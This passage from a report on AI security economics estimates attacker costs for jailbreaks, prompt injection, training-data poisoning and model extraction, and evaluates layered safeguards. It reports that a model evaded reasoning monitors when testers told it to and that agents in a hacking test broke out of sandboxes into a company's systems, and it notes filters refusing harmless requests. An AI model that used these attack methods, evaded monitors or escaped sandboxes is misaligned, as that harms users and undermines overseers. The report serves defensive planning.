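One search can also produce many usable jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking once against Anthropic's filters and obtained 135 variants, so blocking one by its exact wording would leave the attacker with 134 others. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, the variants got past the filter 92 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

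After a patch, attackers may not have to pay the full cost of finding a jailbreak again. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because developers patch those that circulate widely, but they found that the underlying technique often carries over to a new version. If adapting the $20,000 jailbreak costs $1,000 and the same 1,000 people split the cost, each pays $1.

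A jailbreak, like a conventional exploit, is more likely to be patched the more widely it is used, so an attacker who needs one for months has a reason to keep it secret and pay the full $20,000. Researchers can measure the cost of the search in a laboratory test, but they can't predict from it how many people will use the jailbreak.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker can do most of the search for an attack on an open-weight model, then try the result on the real target. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared gradient-based attacks on a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and used them on Qwen3-8B, which has 16 times as many. The attacks succeeded on 99 percent of requests to the small model and 15 percent of requests to the larger one. Using more computation on the small model soon stopped helping.

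The larger model was also open-weight and stood in for a closed one. Both models came from the same developer, and the larger one had no commercial filters around it, so we can't use this result to estimate how often attacks would transfer to a hosted product. It does show that an attacker can prepare an attack without querying the target.

Preparing an attack privately also avoids detection. In the earlier example of two layers of defence, each attempt cost $0.10, and the risk of losing an account added $1. An attacker who makes 1,010 attempts on the hosted model would therefore expect to pay $1,111. If the attacker makes the first 1,000 attempts on a private copy of another model, the risk of losing an account adds $1 only to the last ten, and the expected total falls to $111.

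### A target that changes

The developer can change a hosted model's filters at any time without changing the model's name or telling users, so a jailbreak that worked in July may fail in December, and an outsider can find out only by trying it. A tester who repeated the same jailbreaks every week could detect a change from a sudden drop in the success rate, but couldn't tell from the drop whether the developer had fixed a general weakness or only blocked those exact texts.

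Newer versions aren't always safer either, as Grok 4.5 showed, so a buyer can't correct an old figure by assuming that safeguards have improved.

### The cheapest model on the market

A person who wants a harmful answer doesn't usually care which company's model provides it. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could "shop around" for another. In an attack tree, getting the answer is an OR node over all the models that could give it, so the cost of misuse across the market is the cost of getting the answer from the model that is cheapest to attack.

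By FAR.AI's estimates for the chemical domain, an attacker who can use any of the four models pays $102, the cost of a first universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Making the two strongest models ten times as hard to jailbreak would not change that cost. Making Grok 4.5 as hard to jailbreak as those two would raise it only to $307, because Gemini 3.1 Pro would then be the cheapest to jailbreak.

Open-weight models give attackers more routes to an answer. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for their test and to write sample answers for the marking scheme. They also had open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models frequently refused. If an open-weight model's answer is good enough for the attacker, better safeguards on a closed model don't raise the attacker's cost.

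The minimum cost should cover only models of similar ability. If one model can help with a task that no other model can do, its safeguards alone determine what that help costs. Those safeguards add less as other models catch up. A developer that strengthens its safeguards still keeps its own model from being the cheapest choice for attackers, but the market-wide cost depends on other developers' safeguards. Timm and colleagues therefore want every leading model to meet a minimum standard.

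Switching may require the attacker to get a new account and a different jailbreak. Some of the techniques FAR.AI tested raised success rates on both of the weaker models and across several domains, while others helped in only some of these cases.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

A jailbreak can pass the usual tests and still produce a wrong answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. Checking whether a model's bomb instructions work is difficult, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biosecurity. In one version, they reworded ordinary sums to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects, which was enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse. They then jailbroke the models and calculated

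jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92 percent, and jailbreaks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. On the reworded sums, some jailbreaks made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer more than 99 percent of the time but lowered its accuracy by up to 26 percent. Larger models didn't do better. Most jailbreaks lowered accuracy about as much in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as in the 8-billion-parameter version.

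Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found the opposite for newer models. On five science tests, their 28 jailbreaks reduced accuracy by an average of 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7 percent for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. At that setting, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced accuracy by just 2 percent.

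The two studies differ in their methods as well as in the age of the models they tested. In the earlier study, the largest jailbreak taxes came from attacks in which another model rewrites the question, which can lose information. In the later study, most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The later study is the better guide to current models. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on a large jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

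The tax's effect on attacker cost depends on whether the attacker can recognise a correct answer. If the attacker can, and each attempt is independent, a correct answer costs 1/(1 − t) times as much, where t is the tax. A tax of 92 percent multiplies the cost by 12.5, a tax of 33.1 percent by about 1.5, and a tax of 7.7 percent by 1.08.

An attacker who can't check the answers may lose more. Suppose a plan needs ten correct answers and the model is normally right 90 percent of the time (an invented figure). If errors are independent, all ten are right 35 percent of the time. A jailbreak tax of 7.7 percent lowers the model's accuracy to 83 percent, which more than halves the chance that all ten are right, to 16 percent. In a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance on an agentic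 task by an average of 40 percent.

### Attacks that need other units

The cost of a jailbreak can't be compared directly with that of other model-level attacks, because a jailbreak gives the attacker something different and the attacker may not pay for the computation.

| Attack | Useful measure of cost | Who pays to run or train the model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Dollars per useful answer | Attacker |
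| Prompt injection | Dollars per victim | Victim |
| Training-data poisoning | Dollars per document that reaches the training data | Developer |
| Extraction through queries | Dollars per copy of a given quality | Attacker |

#### Prompt injection

One planted text can affect everyone whose AI agent reads it. If writing and planting the text costs D, V agents read it and a share s of them obey, the cost per victim is

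cost per victim = D ÷ (V × s)

In a made-up example, a text costs $2,000 and works on 1 percent of the agents it reaches. If it reaches 10,000 agents, it has 100 victims, at $20 each. If it reaches only 100, it has one victim on average, at $2,000. The success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the cost per victim.

The victims also pay for the tokens. A model provider that closes accounts after suspicious requests would close the victims' accounts, not the attacker's. On the other hand, the attacker may get no feedback from agents that ignore the text. An attacker who can buy the same product can test the text privately first, but may be unable to test an attack on a company's own internal agent beforehand.

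*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that targets particular questions in systems that look up documents before they answer. Five malicious documents per question were enough to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. The cost to measure here is that of getting five documents into the collection, which might be trivial for a public website and very expensive for a company's private files.

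#### Training-data poisoning

In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that a developer later uses to train a model. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models more expensive to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt.

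About 250 documents were enough to plant the behaviour in models of every size tested, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1 percent, as an earlier study assumed, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. The number of documents also mattered more than their percentage of the data in later training, where the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests.

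A document costs the attacker more if most copies never reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a public web page would get through. About 3.4 percent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 percent of comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5 percent of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives

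0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Assuming each attempt costs one cent, the total would be about $1,900. The route also affects the cost, since Graf and colleagues found that text in automated web advertisements was unlikely to reach the training data.

Even this estimate combines two results based on texts of very different lengths. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments in Graf and colleagues' study averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training data, which Graf and colleagues found removes gibberish attacks but keeps about two-thirds of planted false claims. An attacker might therefore need far more than 250 comments, or a different kind of text.

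Planted text may also lose its effect. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues tested comments favouring one company over another. After training as an assistant, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, and that the leading models are much larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not show how many an attacker would need to plant a complex behaviour in a leading model.

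The survey gives an older estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. That is about 40,000 items at $0.0015 each. The estimate covers access to one public dataset, not the cost of changing how a finished model behaves. The attacker may also have to wait months to learn whether a developer used the data and whether the attack worked.

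#### Extraction through queries

An attacker who wants an exact copy of a model's weights needs to collect a minimum amount of the model's output, because each token contains a limited amount of information. If the model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, one token can reveal at most about 17 bits. A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits, so copying it would take at least 480 billion tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that is $4.8 million. This calculation assumes that the file can't be compressed and that the attacker sees only text and knows nothing else about the weights.

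Most attackers would probably settle for less than an exact copy. They could train their own model to imitate the target's responses, and a good imitation of one skill might need far fewer queries. If 200,000 answers at $0.05 each were enough (invented figures), they would cost $10,000. So an analyst can't put a single price on extraction without specifying how good the copy must be. Limiting queries helps the developer against extraction because the attacker needs their own accounts, unlike in a prompt injection.

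### When a ranking is enough

A ranking can be useful even if the costs behind it are uncertain. FAR.AI's ranking stayed the same when the screening rules changed, and also when Timm and colleagues varied the number of queries an attacker would need to confirm a jailbreak from 21 to 441, although the estimated costs changed roughly in proportion to the number of queries. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested their models on two sets of harmful requests and found that the correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.91 on every measure, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

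These checks show that the rankings don't depend much on the formula or the choice of requests, but not whether they would hold for a different attack. For example, whether Qwen3-4B or its safety-trained version is harder to jailbreak depends on the type of attack. With attacks that rewrite the prompt, it also depends on how much computation the attacker uses. The original model was harder to jailbreak with small amounts of computation, but the safety-trained one was harder with large amounts. The computation needed to jailbreak the safety-trained model also varied about fivefold between types of harm, so an average can hide weak areas.

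A ranking is enough for a company choosing between two similar models, provided the order holds across the attacks and harms it cares about. A ranking can also help a developer decide which weakness to fix first, or show that an update has made a model easier to jailbreak. None of these uses requires knowing whether the weaker option costs $100 or $1,000 to attack.

To compare the cost of an attack with an attacker's budget, a defender needs an absolute figure rather than just a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above Grok 4.5, but by FAR.AI's main estimates, an amateur with $1,000 and FAR.AI's toolkit could afford a first universal jailbreak for either model in any domain except biology.

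## How much do layers around a deployed model add to the attacker's cost?

Layers around a model can increase the time a skilled attacker needs to jailbreak it from minutes to hours. Davies cites separate classifiers, models that flag harmful exchanges, as an example of the investment that led to the longer times in AISI's tests. But nobody has shown that such layers make jailbreaking infeasible, and the most detailed evidence of their strength comes from the companies that built them.

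### What each layer costs the attacker and the provider

A request to a hosted model usually has to pass account checks first. The provider may ask for a payment card or proof of identity, so the attacker has to buy or borrow an identity and runs a greater risk of being caught. These checks also drive away some honest customers and delay others. Some abilities need stricter checks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would get access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and other defenders would follow. An outsider's cheapest option might then be to steal a tester's login.

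An input filter reads the request before the model answers. The attacker has to find wording that passes the filter and that the model can still interpret, which takes extra queries and can make the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in answer quality for two attacks of a kind that had defeated Anthropic's earlier filters. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under the other. The provider pays to run the filter on every request, and the filter blocks some harmless ones.

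Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It needs no extra computation when the model runs, but it can make the model refuse harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average 12 attempts per success against Astra and 2.4 against Sol.

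The provider can also monitor the model's internal computation with a probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A disguised request gets past the probe only if the disguise also changes those numbers. Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open-weight model, a probe needs about a twenty-thousandth of the arithmetic of a small separate classifier.

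Monitoring a model's written reasoning costs the provider more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company checks all of Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. If this trend continues, the provider will pay the same for a layer that catches less.

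An output filter checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. The attacker therefore needs an answer that gets past the filter but is still useful. The provider pays to check every answer, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all of its traffic.

The provider can close an account after repeated refusals, which makes failed attempts more expensive for the attacker but can also lock out honest users. Anthropic's latest filters refuse about 1 query in 2,000, so a ban after a single refusal would soon affect daily users. If refusals of harmless queries were independent, only about 1 user in 50,000 would get three or more in 100 queries. They probably aren't independent, because a biologist may ask similar questions all day.

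Patching raises the attacker's cost per day of use by shortening how long a jailbreak works. A hypothetical jailbreak that costs $3,000 to find costs $30 per day if it lasts 100 days, but $300 per day if the provider blocks it after ten. The provider needs staff who can respond quickly, and each patch has to keep working when the model changes. OpenAI runs a 24-hour rapid-response programme and retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

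### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers filter a model's inputs and outputs. Another model generates their training examples, guided by a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

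About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. One report seemed to succeed at first, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output filter had flagged an answer. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest, so an attacker who needs every answer has to put in the effort that the hardest one requires.

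At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, 4,720 hours of work would cost $472,000. A jailbreak could cost less than that. The participants averaged only 26 hours each, so the test doesn't show what a single team could do in 4,720 hours if it built on its own results.

The prototype was also too strict for ordinary use, because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. People spent 4,720 hours attacking the earlier prototype, so that figure and the 0.38-point increase describe different systems.

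Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs, offering bounties of up to $35,000. Their tests had eight questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them in enough detail. The table shows computation relative to the oldest design, which is set at 100.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries per vulnerability | Computation | Ordinary queries refused |
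|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The design with a probe costs the least to run because the probe checks all traffic and sends only about 5.5 percent of it to the filter. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions.

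The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security. Testers found one vulnerability in the probe design in 198,000 queries. If that design were no stronger than the one with two filters in sequence, they would have found one or none about 48 percent of the time. If it were no stronger than the oldest design, they would have done so about 12 percent of the time. Anthropic cut the computation used by the filters by more than 95 percent, and testers found no sign that the filters had become easier to break.

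The attacker's labour cost depends on whose hours one counts. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, or $3,000 at $100 an hour. At the same rate, all participants' 1,736 hours would cost $173,600. An attacker who is no better than the average participant and can't tell in advance which ideas will work should expect to pay closer to the larger figure. A real attacker would also lose accounts. If the provider closed an account after every 100 attack queries and a new one cost $20 (both figures invented), 198,000 queries would use up 1,980 accounts and add $39,600.

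Counting human hours may overstate the cost for an attacker with good software. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the design with two filters in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The price of such tools is likely to fall faster than the wages of skilled people.

### OpenAI's layers and an outside test

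OpenAI uses similar layers but publishes less about their cost to attackers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes refusal training, classifiers that read the model's internal signals, scans that can block an answer as the model writes it, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Looking across conversations matters because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

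Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 at the $1 an hour assumed earlier. A lone professional with RAND's OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford about a seventieth of that search. This comparison overstates OpenAI's advantage, because OpenAI has to find and fix many jailbreaks, while the attacker needs only one that OpenAI missed.

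The safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this hinders honest users, and it lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work too, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. Neither account includes the number of honest requests blocked, so we can't compare the effect on honest users with Anthropic's 0.05 percent.

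The outside evidence is encouraging but limited. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks, and Timm and colleagues report the same for their predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They recommend that other developers screen inputs, reasoning and outputs, so that one layer can catch what another misses. But they tested each product as a whole, so their results can't show how much of the resistance came from any one layer. They also didn't include the adaptive attacks most likely to find a gap between layers.

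### Do the layers multiply?

Adding layers to the same model one at a time gives some idea of what each contributes. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. The last column applies to an attacker who draws prompts at random from that sample.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 6 |
| Refusal training | 14% | 7 |
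| Refusal training and input filter | 2% | 50 |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 200 |

On these prompts, the input filter multiplied the number of attempts needed by seven, and the output filter by another four. Refusal training added almost nothing. Even with no safeguards, the success rate was only 16 percent, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful.

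These results are for a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could do much better. As in the earlier example of two layers, the costs may add rather than multiply if the attacker can tell which layer refused. An answer that stops halfway looks different from a polite refusal. To make every refusal look the same, a provider would have to hold back each answer until the output filter had read all of it, which would make users wait. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that researchers have already defeated a layered pipeline in published work by breaking its stages one after another.

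Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether testing safeguards separately predicts how a stack of them performs. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and old open-weight model, and ran attacks that adapted to each safeguard and then to the whole stack. The strongest safeguard by far was a separate model that judged requests and answers. Without it, attacks on the other six together succeeded for 57 percent of harmful requests. When they attacked those six one at a time, only 47 percent of requests got past every one of them, so the separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

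Adding the six weaker safeguards to the judge was not worthwhile. The judge alone reduced attack success from 74 to 3 percent, and all seven together reduced it to 2 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But on a set of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, the judge alone refused 26 percent and the full stack refused 83 percent, even though each safeguard had looked tolerable by itself. The judge's effectiveness also depended on the attacker, since a different kind of attack raised its failure rate to 19 percent.

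The safeguards other than the judge tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because the model answered some requests readily whichever safeguard was in place. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that failed together more often than two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Filters built from similar models might also fail together, but a buyer who sees two filters miss the same attacks can't assume that replacing one with a different type would help.

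Other tests suggest that combining different types of classifier can help. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared two very different classifiers on one set of prompts and found that only 23 percent of their errors overlapped. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. Both results come from fixed collections of prompts and may not hold against an attacker who optimises against a probe. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, but it blocked only 30 of 800 attack prompts.

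One layer that checks the whole exchange can also protect a model better than two that each check half of it. Anthropic's single filter, which checks the question and answer together, had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as its separate input and output filters. The single filter also used a larger model to check the answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

On this evidence, a provider can expect a good filter to raise the cost of careless attacks severalfold. Until someone has tested all the layers together by attacking them, the provider should assume that their costs to an attacker who adapts add rather than multiply. Bans raise the cost for both kinds of attacker.

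### Agents that use tools

A jailbroken chatbot gives the attacker text, but an attack on an agent can do damage directly, because the agent may be able to send email, run programs or spend money. The agent's operator can prevent this by designing the system so that controlling the model is not enough to do that damage.

The simplest way to raise the attacker's cost is to apply the principle of least privilege. An agent that summarises invoices, for example, doesn't need permission to pay them. Suppose a prompt injection against this agent costs $100, and breaking into the payment system costs another $50,000 (invented figures). A thief needs both, so the theft costs $50,100. If someone then publishes an injection that costs nothing, the theft still costs $50,000. Nobody can estimate the cost of the injection well, but it has almost no effect on the total. An analyst can estimate the rest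 from market prices and timed attacks. The drawback is that the operator needs someone else to pay the invoices.

Many agents need to act on what they read. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), separates untrusted text from the authority to act. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, in the form of a short program. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use tools or change the plan. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks a set of rules before each tool call.

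Separating the two models would not be enough without the rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a document, and an attacker has changed the address. The agent would follow the user's plan but send the report to the attacker. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, CaMeL can block this because the program records that the address came from an untrusted source, and the rules can forbid sending private data to such an address.

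CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, with task performance that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". Performance probably suffers most in tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, because CaMeL's planning model has to write the plan without reading the document. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too loose lets attacks through. An injection could still make the reading model return a false summary, which might be all the attacker wants.

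An approval step requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for asking before financial transactions. But this behaviour comes from training, so an injection that takes control of the model might also stop it from asking. A confirmation required by the bank doesn't depend on what the model does. Either kind of approval takes the user's time, and people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day may stop reading the requests.

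A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. To do damage outside it, an attacker who controls the agent also needs a flaw in the sandbox or a mistake in its configuration. OpenAI uses sandboxes, isolated test environments and restricted network access for its most capable models. These boundaries failed in 2026, when agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and network controls.

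A sandbox can fail because of one wrong setting, but its owner can look for that setting by listing every connection the sandbox allows, trying each one and repeating the check after every change. No such list exists for the texts that might jailbreak a model. The cost of escaping a sandbox is still uncertain, but red teams and bug bounties can measure it as they do for other software.

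## How should attacker cost guide an AI security budget?

A defender should spend the next dollar where it most raises the cost of the attacker's cheapest path, and stop when the attack is no longer profitable or when the money would prevent more loss elsewhere. To choose where to spend, the defender needs an attack tree and the prices of the available defences. To decide when to stop, they also need to estimate what the attacker would gain and what the owner would lose.

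### Three purchases for the weight-theft tree

In the invented tree for stealing model weights, the thief can steal a login for $60,000, exploit the serving software for $110,000 or bribe an insider for $150,000. Suppose the developer can buy three defences, also at invented prices. Login keys, the stronger second factor in the earlier example, cost $30,000 and raise the thief's cost of stealing a login to $165,000. A sandbox around the serving software costs $50,000 and raises the cost of exploiting that software to $260,000. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights costs $60,000 and raises the cost of bribing an insider to $400,000.

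| Purchase, in order | Price | Cheapest path afterwards | Increase per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 (login) | |
| Login keys | $30,000 | $110,000 (software) | $1.67 |
| Sandbox | $50,000 | $150,000 (insider) | $0.80 |
| Two-person approval | $60,000 | $165,000 (login) | $0.25 |

A developer who looked at each path separately would buy these in the wrong order. They would start with two-person approval because it has the best ratio of the three, adding $250,000 to the cost of bribery, or more than $4 per dollar spent. But the cheapest theft would still cost $60,000.

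Buying one defence at a time can also fail. If bribery cost $110,000, the same as the software path, a developer who had already bought the keys would gain nothing from adding only the sandbox or only the approval rule. Buying both would raise the attacker's minimum cost to $165,000, so the developer should compare whole packages of defences. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) treats the choice as a knapsack problem, in which the aim is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. It also counts indirect costs, such as slower work and staff getting around a control to finish their tasks. If researchers copy weights many times a day, the approval rule could cost far more than $60,000.

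### When the attack stops paying

The developer can stop raising the cost for a particular thief once the return on attack, the attacker's gain divided by the attacker's cost, falls below 1. If the stolen weights are worth $140,000 to the thief, the return is 2.3 with no new defences, 1.3 with the keys, and 0.93 with the keys and the sandbox, so the approval rule isn't needed against this thief. If the weights are worth $1 million, the return is still about 6 with all three defences.

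The University of Innsbruck's *Measuring Return on Attack* project, which plans to estimate attackers' costs from published exploit prices, uses the same stopping point. In practice, a developer faces many possible thieves who would gain different amounts, so each increase in cost deters some of them. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 million and each defence lasts a year. If there is a 5 percent chance that year of a thief who would pay $60,000 but not $110,000, the keys prevent an expected loss of $100,000 and cost $30,000. If there is a 1 percent chance of a thief who would pay $150,000 but not $165,000, the approval rule prevents an expected loss of $20,000 but costs $60,000, so the developer should spend the money elsewhere.

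That conclusion assumes the attacker is an outsider who has to bribe someone. A disgruntled researcher who wants to steal the weights pays no bribe, and the approval rule may be the best purchase of the three against such an insider.

*Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective* (Cremonini and Martini, 2005) proposed using return on attack alongside return on investment, the figure security vendors usually gave their customers. In its example, amateur intruders cost a firm $1,000 a year. Hardening the firm's operating systems prevents 75 percent of this loss for $300, while an intrusion detector prevents 33 percent for $100. Return on investment is 1.5 for hardening and 2.3 for the detector, so a firm judging by that figure alone would buy the detector. But hardening cuts the attackers' return to a quarter of its original level, while the detector cuts it only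 to about two-thirds.

Measuring the attacker's return can also show a decline in security that the defender's return on investment does not. If a firewall's effectiveness falls from 90 to 45 percent and its cost also halves, the defender's return on investment stays the same, but the attacker's return rises from 10 to 55 percent of its level without defenses. With hardened systems behind the weakened firewall, the attacker's return would rise to only about 14 percent, assuming the two layers fail independently.

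### How much to spend in total

A defender also needs a way to set the total budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, compare each dollar of security with the loss it prevents. The net benefit of spending z dollars is

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. An attempt succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends an extra z. The expected loss is therefore S(z, v) × L, and the firm should keep spending until one more dollar would reduce it by only one dollar.

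In one of their examples, a firm expects to lose $400,000 if it spends nothing on security, and spending z dollars divides the chance of a breach by 1 + z/100,000. The first $100,000 halves that chance, which cuts the expected loss by $200,000. A second $100,000 would cut it by only about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of the function S, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. One of these families shows where the limit comes from. Each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so if the first dollar prevents x dollars of expected loss, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is

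best share = ln(x) ÷ x

The share is 35 percent when x is 2, peaks at 37 percent when x is about 2.7, and falls to 23 percent at 10 and under 5 percent at 100. It falls on either side of the peak because very effective defences remove most of the risk for little money, while weak ones soon cost more than they save. The 37 percent is a ceiling, and a firm that treats it as a target would usually spend too much.

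For the same family, with a potential loss of $400,000 and the same productivity setting, spending is worthwhile only if an attempt has between about a 10 percent and a 70 percent chance of success. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much. An AI assistant that almost anyone can manipulate may be above that range, and its owner would then do better to remove its access to valuable data than to buy more filters.

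#### Where the 37 percent limit fails

The limit depends on the shape of S, which nobody has measured for most defences. Gordon and Loeb assume that risk starts to fall with the first dollar and that new defences have no fixed cost. But if a firm can eliminate an expected loss of $100,000 only by buying a $95,000 system, and cheaper systems do nothing, it should spend 95 percent of the expected loss.

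Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every smooth function that satisfies their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it doesn't by constructing functions for which the optimal spending is arbitrarily close to 50 percent. Relaxing one technical condition on how smoothly the risk falls brings the figure close to 100 percent. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that either of the original families of functions describes a real situation.

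The model also assumes that the firm's spending doesn't affect the chance that someone will attack, so it leaves out the deterrence that a budget based on attacker cost is meant to provide. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest, and finds that the original model often recommends too little. Against such an attacker, a defender may have reason to spend as much as the whole potential loss. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. For example, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in clusters.

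A developer can use the model to check whether a budget is far too large, but shouldn't cut a budget just because it exceeds 37 percent of the expected loss.

### How to split a fixed budget

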